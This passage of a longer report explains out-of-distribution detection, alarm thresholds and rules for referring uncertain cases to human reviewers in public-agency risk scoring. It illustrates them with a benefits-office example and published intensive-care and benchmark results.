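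Ordered answers such as "never", "sometimes" and "often" are easier to handle. Costa and Hennig treat each answer as a band on an unseen numerical scale and replace it with the expected value on that scale, given the person's other features. They can then use the Mahalanobis distance. The method also works for yes-or-no features, but not for regions, which have no order.

Missing values can cause false alarms. Suppose a claimant's declared hours are 2 standard deviations above average, but the pay field is empty. If the office fills in the average pay, the claimant is placed at (2, 0), a distance of 4.6, and is flagged. Filling in 1.8, the expected pay for people with those hours, gives a distance of 2.0, the same as scoring the claimant on hours alone.

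| Method | Unordered categories | Missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Range and consistency checks | Looks for rare categories within a group | Can treat "missing" as a group of its own |
| Mahalanobis distance | Needs yes-or-no columns | Leaves the feature out or fills in an expected value |
| Nearest neighbours | Can count matches and mismatches | Can compare only the features that both cases have |
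| Isolation forest | Usually needs yes-or-no columns | Follows both sides of a cut and averages the results |
| Gaussian mixture | Poorly suited to them | Calculates the density of the recorded features alone |
| Autoencoder | Needs yes-or-no columns or a version for mixed data | Usually needs the blanks filled in first |
| Scores from the predictor | Depends on the predictor | Depends on the predictor |

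When a case is missing the value needed for a cut, an isolation forest can follow both sides and weight each by its share of past cases. Dietterich and Zemicheal recommend this method, but they studied values that were missing completely at random. In a benefits office, an empty employer field may mean that the claimant is self-employed. OutlierTree can use that information because it keeps cases with missing values in a separate group.

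### Setting the alarm level

A score is of little use to an official until the office sets a threshold for flagging cases. The usual method starts with ordinary cases that the office did not use to build the detector. A detector tends to give lower scores to the cases it was built on, because they helped determine what it treats as normal.

Suppose the office scores 2,000 ordinary claims that it has set aside and puts the alarm level at the 20th-highest score. About 1 percent of ordinary claims will then trigger the alarm, or around 50 a week if the office handles 5,000 a week. The true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.5 percent, because the estimate is based on only 20 claims. With 100 claims set aside, a 1 percent level would depend on a single claim.

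This method controls the rate of false alarms but says nothing about how many unusual cases the detector will miss. Statisticians sometimes set the level so that a whole batch of ordinary cases will probably produce no alarm at all. For a 5 percent chance of any false alarm among n independent cases, the rate per case must be

α = 1 − 0.95^(1/n).

The false-alarm rate allowed per case is about 0.0005 for 100 cases, as Costa and Hennig note. For 5,000 claims it is about 1 in 100,000, which a benefits office could not estimate from 2,000 held-out claims. The office would do better to decide how many false alarms its caseworkers can handle.

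Anyone using an alarm for unusual cases should check its rate for each group as well as overall. An overall rate of 1 percent could mean 0.5 percent for most claimants and 10 percent for a minority of about one in twenty. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to decide which predictions to pass to a person.

### Telling the official what caused the alarm

A caseworker who sees only "unusual case" has to search the whole file. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser show how to split the squared Mahalanobis distance exactly between features and pairs of features. If ωⱼₖ is the entry of Σ⁻¹ for features j and k, feature k contributes

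φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ) ωⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over all the features. For the claimant at (2, −2), hours and pay contribute 40 each. A further split shows that about 76 of the total of 80 comes from the combination and only about 2 from each feature by itself. The office could turn this into a message such as "pay is very low for the declared hours".

The split can also point to the wrong feature. A claimant at (2, 0) has a squared distance of about 21, and the formula assigns all of it to hours because pay is exactly average. But the claimant earns far less than people with those hours usually do, so the caseworker may need to ask about pay.

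OutlierTree's alarms are easier to read because they give the suspicious value, the group and the usual range within it. With an autoencoder, the office can list the features the network reconstructed least accurately. For other detectors, Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest SHAP, a general method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a score. SHAP can slow scoring considerably. Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend showing experts the highest-scoring cases before an organisation starts using a detector, to check that the features behind the alarms make sense.

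These explanations tell the caseworker where to look. They don't show whether the risk score is too high or too low.

### Context-Calibrated Detection

Held-out claims usually come from the same towns and offices as the training data. An alarm threshold based on them may be too low for a town the detector has never seen, where even ordinary claims look slightly unusual and could set off the alarm. In the gesture dataset Wu and colleagues studied, TabPFN's median confidence was higher for a kind of gesture missing from the examples (0.76) than for familiar kinds from new sources (0.51), so an alarm based on low confidence would have tended to flag the familiar kinds instead of the missing one.

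Wu and colleagues' Context-Calibrated Detection, which dates from November 2026, tries to separate new people or places from new kinds of case. It works with models such as TabPFN, which need no retraining when an office removes some of their examples. Suppose an office uses such a model to sort incorrect claims by cause, such as unreported earnings, an undeclared partner or a clerical error. The detector should accept these familiar causes in a new town but flag a cause that the examples never included, such as identity theft. The procedure has six steps:

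1. **Leave out whole towns.** The office divides its past claims into up to five sets, keeping each town's claims together. It removes one set at a time and scores those claims using only the others as examples. It then repeats the exercise with random sets, so that most claims still have others from their own town among the examples.
2. **Learn what newness looks like.** The scores from the left-out towns show how ordinary claims from an unseen town score. The office ranks a new claim against them and converts its rank to a position on a normal curve. A distance larger than 99 percent of those for familiar towns would count as 2.3. If it is larger than only 80 percent of those for left-out towns, it counts as 0.8.
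3. **Measure three distances.** One is the average distance to the ten nearest past claims. Another is the same distance measured only along directions that separate the known causes. The last is a Mahalanobis distance in the model's internal representation.
4. **Weight the distances.** Let S be the chance that a distance is larger for a claim from a left-out town than for one from a familiar town. The weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − 0.5|. A distance with S = 0.5 shows no consistent reaction to newness and gets full weight, while one with S = 0.8 gets 0.4 of that. The weighted sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, is v.
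5. **Add the model's confidence.** The office converts low confidence to a score u in the same way as the distances. Its weight, a, is the share of claims from left-out towns for which the model still gives one cause a probability above 0.9.
6. **Combine them.** The final score is (v + a × u)/(1 + a), and a high value suggests an unknown kind of case.

If v is 2, u is 0.5 and a is 0.25, the final score is 2.125/1.25 = 1.7. The model's confidence has little influence here because it is rarely high for new towns. Even when a reaches its maximum of 1, the distances still have half the weight.

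The procedure needs no examples of unusual cases, but it assumes that past and future towns are random draws from the same population. If all the past towns are large cities, leaving them out one set at a time shows what another large city would look like, but not what a seaside resort would look like. Wu and colleagues also designed and tested the method for tables with at least three outcome classes. A model that predicts only whether there is an overpayment has two classes and no obvious missing one, so an office could not assume the method would work for it.

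### Cases that look ordinary

All these detectors calculate their scores from the recorded features, so they can't single out the woman whose employer closed. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to flag her would also flag everyone else with the same record.

Detectors also miss changes in how the features relate to the outcome, because they check only for changes in the features themselves. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call a change in the features covariate shift if p(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the features, stays the same. In the seaside town with seasonal lets, it is p(y | x) that has changed.

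Comparing the whole town with the training data might reveal an unusual number of frequent movers, but it would give the same result in a town where frequent moves indicated the same risk as in the cities. Context-Calibrated Detection is even less likely to flag a problem, since it is designed to accept familiar kinds of case from new places. Only a local calibration check would show that the seaside scores are too high.

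## How well the flags work

Testing an OOD detector requires cases known to be unusual, so researchers usually leave a group out of the training data, such as newborns or patients from another hospital, and later mix that group with new ordinary cases. The standard measure is again AUROC, which here means the chance that the detector scores a random unusual case above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A result below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank unusual cases as more ordinary than the ordinary ones.

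Detectors do very well in these tests when the unusual cases look nothing like the training data, but they often do little better than guessing when the difference is subtle. Most of the detailed evidence comes from hospitals.

### Tests on intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used records of 21,139 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 stays at other US hospitals. They trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital, and treated each model's uncertainty about a patient as a sign that the patient was unusual. For comparison, they tried an autoencoder and a simple density model, neither of which predicts deaths.

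One test imitated corrupted data. The researchers picked a feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set, and repeated this 100 times with different features. For most of the predictive models, the AUROC fell further below 0.5 as the multiplier grew, even though more extreme values should be easier to detect. These models had become more confident, as logistic regression did for the claimant with 20 employers. The autoencoder, the density model and two of the predictive models did not have this problem, though one of those two predictive models was poor at predicting deaths.

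The researchers also left whole groups of patients out of training, including newborns, emergency admissions, and people with epilepsy or kidney failure, and then tried to detect them. Only the newborns stood out. The emergency patients were the most worrying group, because the models could barely detect them and also predicted their deaths much less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. A hospital that trained its model without emergency patients would have received poor predictions about them with no warning.

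In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023, published in a medical informatics journal in 2025), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná ran a larger comparison of seven detectors that learn what ordinary patients look like and 17 that use a neural network trained to predict deaths. For far-OOD cases, which plainly differ from the training data, they built the detectors on one public database and tested them on patients from another. For near-OOD cases, which resemble the training data, they split a single database, for instance by treating patients over 70 as ordinary and everyone else as unusual.

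The table gives the AUROC of four detectors. The last two use the same neural network.

| Ordinary patients | Unusual patients | Autoencoder | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance in the network | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU database | MIMIC-IV database | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.636 |
| MIMIC-IV database | eICU database | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.195 |
| Cardiovascular unit (MIMIC-IV) | Other units | 0.794 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
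| Caucasian (eICU) | Other ethnicities | 0.551 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| Over 70 (eICU) | 70 or younger | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.471 |
| Over 70 (MIMIC-IV) | 70 or younger | 0.568 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.539 |

The best detectors almost solved the far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) problem. The network's own confidence was a much worse guide. In one direction its AUROC was 0.195, which is worse than chance and means that the network was usually more confident about a patient from the unfamiliar database than about one from the database it had learned from. A newer network design, the transformer, raised this figure to 0.661.

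None of the 24 detectors could reliably tell younger patients from older ones. This failure matters because the age test stands in for groups that an agency does not know are missing from its training data. An agency that had trained a model only on people over 70 could find everyone younger by checking dates of birth, but it would have no similar check for those groups.

A good detector can still score low on near-OOD cases. If the records of younger and older patients overlap heavily, for example, no detector can separate them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore also multiplied single features, as Ulmer's group had done, to guarantee a difference. The autoencoder's AUROC on the two databases was 0.81 and 0.76 when the multiplier was 10, and 0.90 and 0.87 when it was 1,000. A misplaced decimal point in one field can therefore escape a detector that scores the whole record, which is another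 reason to keep a range check.

Some realistic groups are easier to detect. Zadorozhny and colleagues worked with intensive-care records from Amsterdam and used patients on their last day in the unit as the ordinary cases. Their best detector, a normalising flow, is a neural network that estimates density. It had an AUROC above 0.90 for COVID-19 patients, who were absent from its training data, and three other detectors exceeded 0.70. For patients receiving drugs to support their heart or blood pressure, the flow reached 0.97 to 0.98. These patients were much sicker than people about to leave intensive care, so they probably differed on many features at once.

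The same type of detector was far less dependable in the comparison by Azizmalayeri's group. The flow separated the two databases perfectly in one direction, but its AUROC for patients from other units was only 0.32, compared with 0.79 for the autoencoder. An agency that bought the best detector from one published test could easily find that it performs poorly on the agency's own records.

### Unusual cases and wrong scores

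Li and colleagues argue that many of these failures are built into the methods, so better tuning will not remove them. A common type of detector relies on a model trained to sort familiar cases into known categories. The detector is meant to find cases from a different population, but its output can instead reflect the model's uncertainty about which category fits, or an atypical internal representation of the case.

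Their experiments used images and text. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs. Measuring Mahalanobis distance in the network's internal representation gave an AUROC of 0.537. The training task did not require the details that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned them.

The researchers trained a separate classifier on both ordinary and unusual images to find the limit for any detector that uses such representations. A real detector would not have the unusual images. Even with this advantage and a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier scored an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult set of images, where 1 is perfect. Most detectors did much worse than the limit because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis method by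 more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one collection of unusual images made it worse at detecting others.

Uncertainty scores were no more reliable. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, so even a good model should be uncertain how to label them. The scores separated these photographs from unusual ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images accepted an average of more than 60 percent of unusual ones. One language model was 96 percent accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it accepted more than 90 percent of the examples from two other text collections.

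Li and colleagues extend the criticism to density models, using an example with a single feature. Suppose the feature averages 0 among ordinary claims and 2 among unusual ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A perfect density model of the ordinary claims treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Simply treating higher values as more unusual gives 0.92, although it describes ordinary claims very poorly. A benefits office could choose the better ranking only if it already knew that unusual claims tend to have high values.

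A public agency might not much care where a case comes from, as long as the score is right. Results from Ulmer and colleagues support that view. The patients in their two databases looked so different that they hardly overlapped, yet models trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged every patient from the second database to little benefit. Detection failed for the emergency patients, whose scores were poor.

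The same reply applies to Li's text experiment. One of the two unfamiliar collections poses the same kind of question as the training data, so the model's confidence may have been justified. Li and colleagues say that many users would prefer a model that handles mild changes to one that only flags them. Improving one ability can harm the other. When they trained an image model to give low confidence on a sample of outliers, it detected most kinds of new object better, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10 percent.

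*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) distinguishes detecting novelty from predicting whether a model's output is correct, and notes that researchers can use some of the same scores for both. A model's uncertainty looks more useful for predicting errors, because borderline cases produce more of them. But many of those errors are unavoidable even if the risk score is right, and uncertainty would not reveal a confident error like the one for the claimant with 20 employers.

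*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) takes a more direct approach by training a second model to predict the errors of the first. The paper reports good results on US census data, where the task was to predict incomes and the population changed between states and years. But the second model also learns from past cases, so its training data would include no more people with 20 employers than the first model's.

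Nguyen and colleagues' detector, meant for models such as TabPFN, tries to raise an alarm only when a shift harms accuracy. The office briefly retrains the model's final part to stay correct on ordinary cases with known outcomes while contradicting its earlier predictions on a new batch of cases. These aims conflict if the new batch is ordinary, but the model can achieve both if the batch is very different, so its error on the known cases ends up unusually low. The office repeats the exercise on ordinary batches to learn what counts as unusually low.

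On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and had the best balance between catching those and ignoring harmless ones. Two qualifications weaken the result:

- The mathematical proof covers only extreme shifts. The researchers checked its main condition on ten datasets, and none met it at realistic levels of change.
- In the main comparison, they chose one training setting for each dataset with the help of data that they knew had shifted. An office would not have such data in advance, and the guaranteed limit on false alarms does not apply when the setting is chosen this way.

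The method also tests cases in batches, so an office might use it to detect that its model was failing in a new town, but could not use it to pick out one unusual claimant among thousands of ordinary ones.

### New people and places

Most tests of detectors split the data at random, so their ordinary cases come from people, hospitals or towns that also appear in the training data. Wu and colleagues measured how much this raises detectors' scores. They counted a case as unusual only if its outcome was missing from the training examples.

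They tested eight detectors on six prediction tasks, first with ordinary cases from familiar sources and then with ordinary cases from new ones. The change altered the detectors' ranking and lowered every detector's AUROC, by amounts ranging from 5.2 percentage points for the isolation forest to 15.8 for the Mahalanobis distance inside TabPFN.

They then compared 17 detectors on 14 tables. The results below include their own method, Context-Calibrated Detection.

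| Detector | AUROC with familiar sources | AUROC with new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Context-Calibrated Detection | 0.865 | 0.818 |
| Mahalanobis distance inside TabPFN | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| OutFormer | 0.748 | 0.682 |
| Isolation forest | 0.713 | 0.705 |
| TabPFN's confidence | 0.676 | 0.566 |

Context-Calibrated Detection was barely better than the Mahalanobis distance with familiar sources but 8 points better with new ones, so it avoided much of the usual loss. It also beat a specially tuned nearest-neighbour detector on 12 of the 14 tables. It led its closest competitor, a version of TabPFN adapted to detect outliers, by 6.9 points, but the lead varied so much between tables that it could have been due to chance.

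Despite its average score, Context-Calibrated Detection failed on some tables. Its lowest AUROC was 0.488, about the same as guessing. The average also depended on which outcome was left out. The main test left out the rarest suitable outcome in each table. When the researchers left out the second rarest instead, the average fell to 0.689, though this was still the highest of the 11 detectors they tried. An office can't choose which kind of case will be new, so both averages are equally relevant.

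TabPFN's own confidence performed especially badly. Its AUROC was below 0.24 on four tables because its confidence was usually higher for the unknown outcome than for the known ones. A nearest-neighbour method scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on three of those tables.

### A benchmark of 2,446 datasets

Small collections of test data can make one type of detector look better than it is. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) examined ADBench, the most widely used collection, which has 57 datasets. They concluded that its outliers mostly resemble random noise spread across all the features. Distance-based detectors are good at finding such outliers, which may explain why the simple nearest-neighbour method rivals far more complicated ones on ADBench.

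Their replacement has 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, the outliers are events such as fraud, faults or failures. Another 856 come from ordinary classification data, with the most common class treated as normal and samples from the other classes treated as outliers. The remaining 800 are synthetic.

Researchers compared 14 detectors and found that none was best everywhere. OutFormer, which several of the researchers had developed, had the best average rank and won 69 percent of its comparisons with other detectors. A group of Gaussian mixtures won 68 percent but took much longer to run. The local outlier factor won 58 percent, nearest neighbours 55 percent and the isolation forest 34 percent.

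OutFormer may not keep its lead in a public agency. In the tests by Wu's group, it did worse than the nearest-neighbour method whether the ordinary cases came from familiar or new sources. The kind of unusual case therefore seems to matter at least as much as how sophisticated the detector is. The benchmark also divides ordinary cases at random, so it does not measure how detectors respond to cases from new towns or offices.

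Two choices in building the benchmark limit it further. The researchers removed the categorical features from the 790 datasets with real anomalies, but much of the information in a benefits record is categorical, including region, type of tenancy and household status. They also kept only datasets in which a random forest trained on labelled outliers could detect them with an AUROC of at least 0.60. This is sensible when comparing detectors, but it removes the hardest cases, including any whose unusual feature is missing from the record.

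A random forest trained on labelled outliers consistently beat OutFormer on the real datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the random forest, because the researchers kept only datasets on which such a model worked. The result still suggests that an agency with a good collection of past unusual cases should use those cases to train a model, provided that new ones resemble them, as they did in the benchmark.

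### False alarms when unusual cases are rare

AUROC takes no account of how rare unusual cases are. Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are unusual. Its detector catches 80 percent of the unusual claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the ordinary ones:

- Unusual claims flagged: 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
- Ordinary claims flagged: 0.10 × 99,000 = 9,900
- Total flagged: 10,700

Only 800 of the 10,700 flagged claims, or 7.5 percent, are unusual. In general, if π is the share of all cases that are unusual, t the share of unusual cases caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged cases that are unusual is

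πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

A flagged claim is 7.5 times as likely to be unusual as a claim picked at random, and only 200 of the 89,300 unflagged claims, or about 0.2 percent, are unusual. But a caseworker opening flagged files would find about 12 ordinary claims for every unusual one, and some of the unusual claims would have accurate scores. If the recommendation was wrong for half of the unusual claims, the caseworker would find one such error in about every 27 flagged files.

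This detector is better than most of those in the harder tests. Its AUROC is about 0.93 if the scores of ordinary and unusual cases both follow normal curves with the same spread. Using the same assumption and the same 10 percent false-alarm rate, we can roughly estimate what other results would mean for the office.

| AUROC | Comparable result | Unusual claims caught, out of 1,000 | Total flagged | Share that are unusual |
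|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Autoencoder, patients 70 or younger (MIMIC-IV) | 150 | 10,050 | 1.5% |
| 0.82 | Context-Calibrated Detection, new sources | 500 | 10,400 | 4.8% |
| 0.93 | The detector in the example | 800 | 10,700 | 7.5% |
| 0.998 | Autoencoder, different database | 997 | 10,897 | 9.1% |

Even with near-perfect detection, about ten ordinary claims would be flagged for every unusual one, because the 9,900 false alarms would remain. Lowering the false-alarm rate improves this ratio much more. If the office in the example raised the alarm threshold until the detector flagged only 1 percent of ordinary claims, it would flag 990 ordinary claims and about 420 unusual ones. About 30 percent of flagged claims would then be unusual, but the office would miss 580 unusual claims instead of 200.

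The result also depends on how common unusual cases are, which an agency rarely knows. If 10,000 of the 100,000 claims were unusual, the original detector would flag 8,000 of them and 9,000 ordinary ones, so nearly half the flags would be correct. A detector might therefore be useful during the first months in a new region but become a nuisance once the model has been trained on local cases.

The false-alarm rate in use may differ from the rate the office intended. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, set five detectors to flag 5 percent of ordinary records in a census dataset. Among real people with the favourable outcome, the detectors flagged between 4.4 and 7.9 percent. Across 100,000 such records, that would mean between 4,400 and 7,900 false alarms.

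The same experiments showed that detectors can disagree widely. Ali used a program to alter credit records until a lending model would approve them. A Gaussian mixture flagged 56 percent of the altered records as unusual, while another detector set to the same false-alarm rate flagged 16 percent.

### Records outside medicine

There seem to be no published tests of these detectors on benefits, tax, immigration or justice case files. The closest substitutes are tests on census surveys and credit records. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tested whether a detector could distinguish Californians in US census data from people in other states by how a model used their features. On a task about residential mobility, the detector's AUROC was below 0.70 for every state except Puerto Rico.

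A weak signal does not mean a model is safe to use. In the tests by Liu's group, described earlier, an income-prediction model from California lost almost as much accuracy in South Dakota as in Puerto Rico. The tasks differ, so the results cannot be matched state by state, but a detector that reacted strongly only to Puerto Rico could miss other serious failures.

Medical results may not predict how well detectors would work in a benefits office. Ulmer's group derived 588 features from repeated measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. An illness can affect many of these features at once, which helps a detector. A claimant's unusual circumstances might affect only one field in their record, or none. But a short benefits record has fewer irrelevant features to obscure an important difference, which could make detection easier.

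Another difference is that Azizmalayeri's group excluded patients from one database if they lacked values for the selected features, whereas an office could hardly exclude claimants who left part of a form blank. Those claimants may be the ones whose circumstances fit the form badly. The group urges caution in applying its findings even to other kinds of health record.

Researchers could test detectors on existing justice data. *Access Denied* (2025) used a public dataset of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia to study how well outsiders can audit a model for racial bias. Using the same records, researchers could leave a group such as the oldest parolees out of the training data, then measure whether the detector flags them and whether the risk scores are less accurate for them.

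An agency could run this test on its own files before buying a detector. A benefits office might leave all self-employed claimants, or one whole town, out of the training data. It would need to know the true outcomes for the group it left out to find out whether the flagged claims also had less accurate scores. That includes the outcomes of claims that inspectors had not thought worth checking.

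## Deciding which cases go to a person

An agency may refer a case to a person because an OOD detector flags it or, more commonly, because the risk score leaves too much doubt about the outcome. Reviews take staff time and make claimants wait, so the agency needs a rule for when one is worthwhile.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. A classifier should decline to decide when even its best decision has a higher expected cost than declining. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office can review a claim at a cost of 1 unit and always settles it correctly. As before, a wrongful suspension costs 3 units and a missed overpayment 7. If p is the probability that the office is overpaying the claimant, the expected costs are:

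- Keep paying: 7p
- Suspend: 3(1 − p)
- Refer: 1

Referral is cheaper than paying when 7p > 1, which means p is above 1/7 (about 0.14). It is cheaper than suspending when 3(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below 2/3 (about 0.67). The office should therefore pay claimants scored below 0.14, suspend those above 0.67 and refer everyone in between. A review saves the most at p = 0.30, where it replaces an expected loss of 2.1 units with a cost of 1. If a review cost more than 2.1 units, no claim would be worth referring.

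In the textbook version, either kind of mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for this version, under which the model declines when the probability p satisfies c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the model decides only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. On either side of this band, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same one.

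A badly wrong score can still put a case on the wrong side of the band. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. In the benefits office, the woman whose employer closed has a score of 0.42, so a caseworker reviews her claim and can read the letter in her file. But logistic regression gave the claimant with 20 employers a score of 0.99, which leads to suspension without a review. The office needs another trigger, such as an OOD score, to catch that case.

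Reviews can also cost more for some people than for others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a form of the rule that allows for this. If a review costs 1.5 units for a claimant who needs an interpreter, the band for that claimant runs from 0.21 to 0.50. With a score of 0.60, they would lose the payment without a review, while anyone else would get one. This minimises total cost but gives fewer reviews to people who may already find it hard to explain their circumstances.

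### Errors, queues and delay

The band narrows when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose caseworkers get 10 percent of reviews wrong, whether or not the office is overpaying the claimant. The expected cost of referral is then

1 + 0.1 × 3(1 − p) + 0.1 × 7p = 1.3 + 0.4p.

This is lower than the cost of either automatic decision only for scores between about 0.20 and 0.50.

| Cost of a review | Reviews that are wrong | Scores worth referring |
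|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.14 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| 1.5 | None | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 20% | None |

At a cost of 1 unit, no score is worth referring once caseworkers get more than about 26 percent of reviews wrong. Even at a 20 percent error rate, the woman whose employer closed, with a score of 0.42, falls outside the referral band, and the office would suspend her without anyone reading the letter. The calculation applies the reviewers' average error rate to her, but her case is easy for a person to settle, so their error rate on it should be lower.

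Overload can raise both the cost and the error rate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy changes with the number of cases already handled, and keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a cost for every case in the queue, so the referral rule depends on the backlog. If no more cases arrive and reviewers finish one case a day with probability μ, referring another case when b are already waiting adds

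h(b + 1)/μ

to the total cost of waiting, where h is the cost of keeping one case waiting for a day.

Suppose h is 0.01 units and the office completes one review a day. A referral adds 0.01 units when nobody is waiting and 0.5 when 49 people are. With 109 waiting, it adds 1.1 units, which brings the full cost of a review to 2.1, and the office should stop referring claims. The full rule also allows for cases that have yet to arrive. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the backlog into account was essential to keeping costs down when reviewers could not keep up, but made no difference when they cleared each case before the next one arrived. As with a cut-off set by capacity, a claimant's treatment would depend partly on how busy the office was.

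Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the model's recommendations can be checked only when an expert reviews the case. A model that looks reliable by luck may therefore stop getting the reviews that would expose its errors. Their method initially rates the model as less reliable than the evidence suggests, and refers more cases to experts until enough reviews have come back. The experts in their tests are never wrong, which makes those reviews more informative than an agency's would be.

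Waiting for a review can harm claimants. If the office stops payment during the review, about 70 of every 100 people referred at a score of 0.30 wait for money they were entitled to. Suppose each week without payment harms an entitled claimant by 0.5 units. With perfect reviewers and a two-week wait, the expected loss from referral is 1 + (1 − p) units, and the referral band shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.50. The office could avoid this harm by continuing to pay during the review, at the risk of overpaying some people for two more weeks. For DWP's flagged advance requests, the median delay is only a day, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases take. In a bail court, a defendant might be held in jail during the review.

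### Deciding fewer cases

Selective classification means letting a model decide only the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off. Developers judge it by the share of cases the model decides and its error rate on those cases. A higher cut-off usually reduces both. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways.

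| Minimum confidence | Share of stays decided | Correct among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A hospital that wanted 93 percent accuracy from this model would have to leave 97 percent of the work to its staff.

Raising the confidence cut-off doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 claims with medium confidence but only 80 of 100 with high confidence. Referring the medium-confidence claims to a person lowers the model's accuracy on the claims it decides from 85 to 80 percent. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the cut-off rises if and only if no confidence range has higher accuracy than all the cases above it combined. An agency can check whether this condition holds on past cases with known outcomes.

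Doku argues that the condition tends to hold when uncertainty comes from a lack of data and to fail when circumstances have changed. One experiment tested a system that predicted film ratings and measured its confidence by the number of earlier ratings available. For people new to the system, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system withheld up to a quarter of its predictions. When the system learned from older ratings and predicted newer ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 after it withheld a tenth of its predictions, then rose to 1.035 at a quarter. The system had plenty of data on some users whose tastes had since changed. Measuring confidence by how closely five models agreed worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

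A benefits office that measured confidence by the number of similar past claims would probably refer the claimant who lives on a boat. It would not refer the seaside tenants, because their records look like those of many people in the cities.

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise "exceptions", cases on which the main model was badly wrong. Doku labelled the largest 5 percent of errors in the training data as exceptions and trained a classifier to predict them. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on the training data but only 0.61 to 0.62 on later ratings, new users and new films, where errors that large were also about three times as common. A large error can come from a lasting weakness in the model or from passing circumstances, so past exceptions may be a poor guide to new ones. The experiment probably overstates the effect of the shift, because models usually make smaller errors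 on the data they learned from, and some of the increase would have appeared on any new data.

### Groups on which the model is confidently wrong

Referral can help some groups much more than others. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 claims, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are rare. Among the ordinary claims, it is confident about 600 and right on 570 of those, and it is right on 225 of the other 300. Among the rare claims, it is confident about 60 but right on only 30 of those, and it is right on 30 of the other 40.

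| | Ordinary claims correct | Rare claims correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides every claim | 88% | 60% |
| Model decides only confident claims: accuracy on those | 95% | 50% |
| All claims, if reviewers settle the rest correctly | 97% | 70% |

On the claims the model decides, overall accuracy rises from 85.5 to about 91 percent, but accuracy on the rare claims falls, and the gap between the rare claims and the others grows from 28 to 45 percentage points. If reviewers made no mistakes, the gap in final decisions would return to about 27 points, but errors would be nine times as common among the rare claims as among the others, up from about three times.

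Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five collections of images and text. As models declined more cases, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the group on which the model was already least accurate. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77 to 95 percent for the group with the next lowest.

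One of their examples concerns chest X-rays of patients with fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be untreated. Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which earlier researchers had already found misleading associations like this one, so the results don't show how common the problem is. They largely fixed it by training models to be about equally accurate for every group, but developers can do this only if they know the groups in advance.

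### Learning to defer

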